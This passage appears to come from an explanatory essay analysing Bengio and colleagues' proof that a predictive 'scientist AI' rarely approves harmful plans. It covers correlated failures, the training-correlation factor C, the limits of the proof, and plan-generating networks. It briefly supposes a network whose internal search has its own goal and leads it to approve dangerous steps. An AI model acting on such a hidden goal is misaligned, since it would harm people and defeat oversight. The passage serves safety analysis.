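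Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan needs the network to approve 30 dangerous steps, and the network has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of all 30 is 1 in 10^60. But one underlying fault, such as a blind spot for a certain type of harm, could cause all 30, and then the relevant probability is that of the fault. An internal search with its own goal would be another such cause. Bengio and colleagues reply that the mistakes would still have to form a rare pattern, whatever caused them, and that nothing in the training directly rewards this pattern.

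Rarity alone isn't very reassuring. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them anyway because reducing loss leads to them. The result therefore depends heavily on C, that is, on whether the things training responds to are correlated with danger. The researchers suggest testing this by checking whether, among networks with similar loss, the gradients and other quantities available to the training process predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, C could be large.

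The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design, says its current research is about such agents.

As with Armstrong's predictive oracle, something has to generate the candidate plans. For scientific experiments, the 2025 paper proposes a separate network that learns to suggest the experiments likely to yield the most information. This network is an amortized policy trained on predicted consequences. The 2026 paper says that success for any learned component that chooses which tools to use should mean better predictions, not effects in the world. That rule can work for a network that suggests experiments, but not for one that suggests routes to the hospital or treatments for a patient, because only their effects make those suggestions good.
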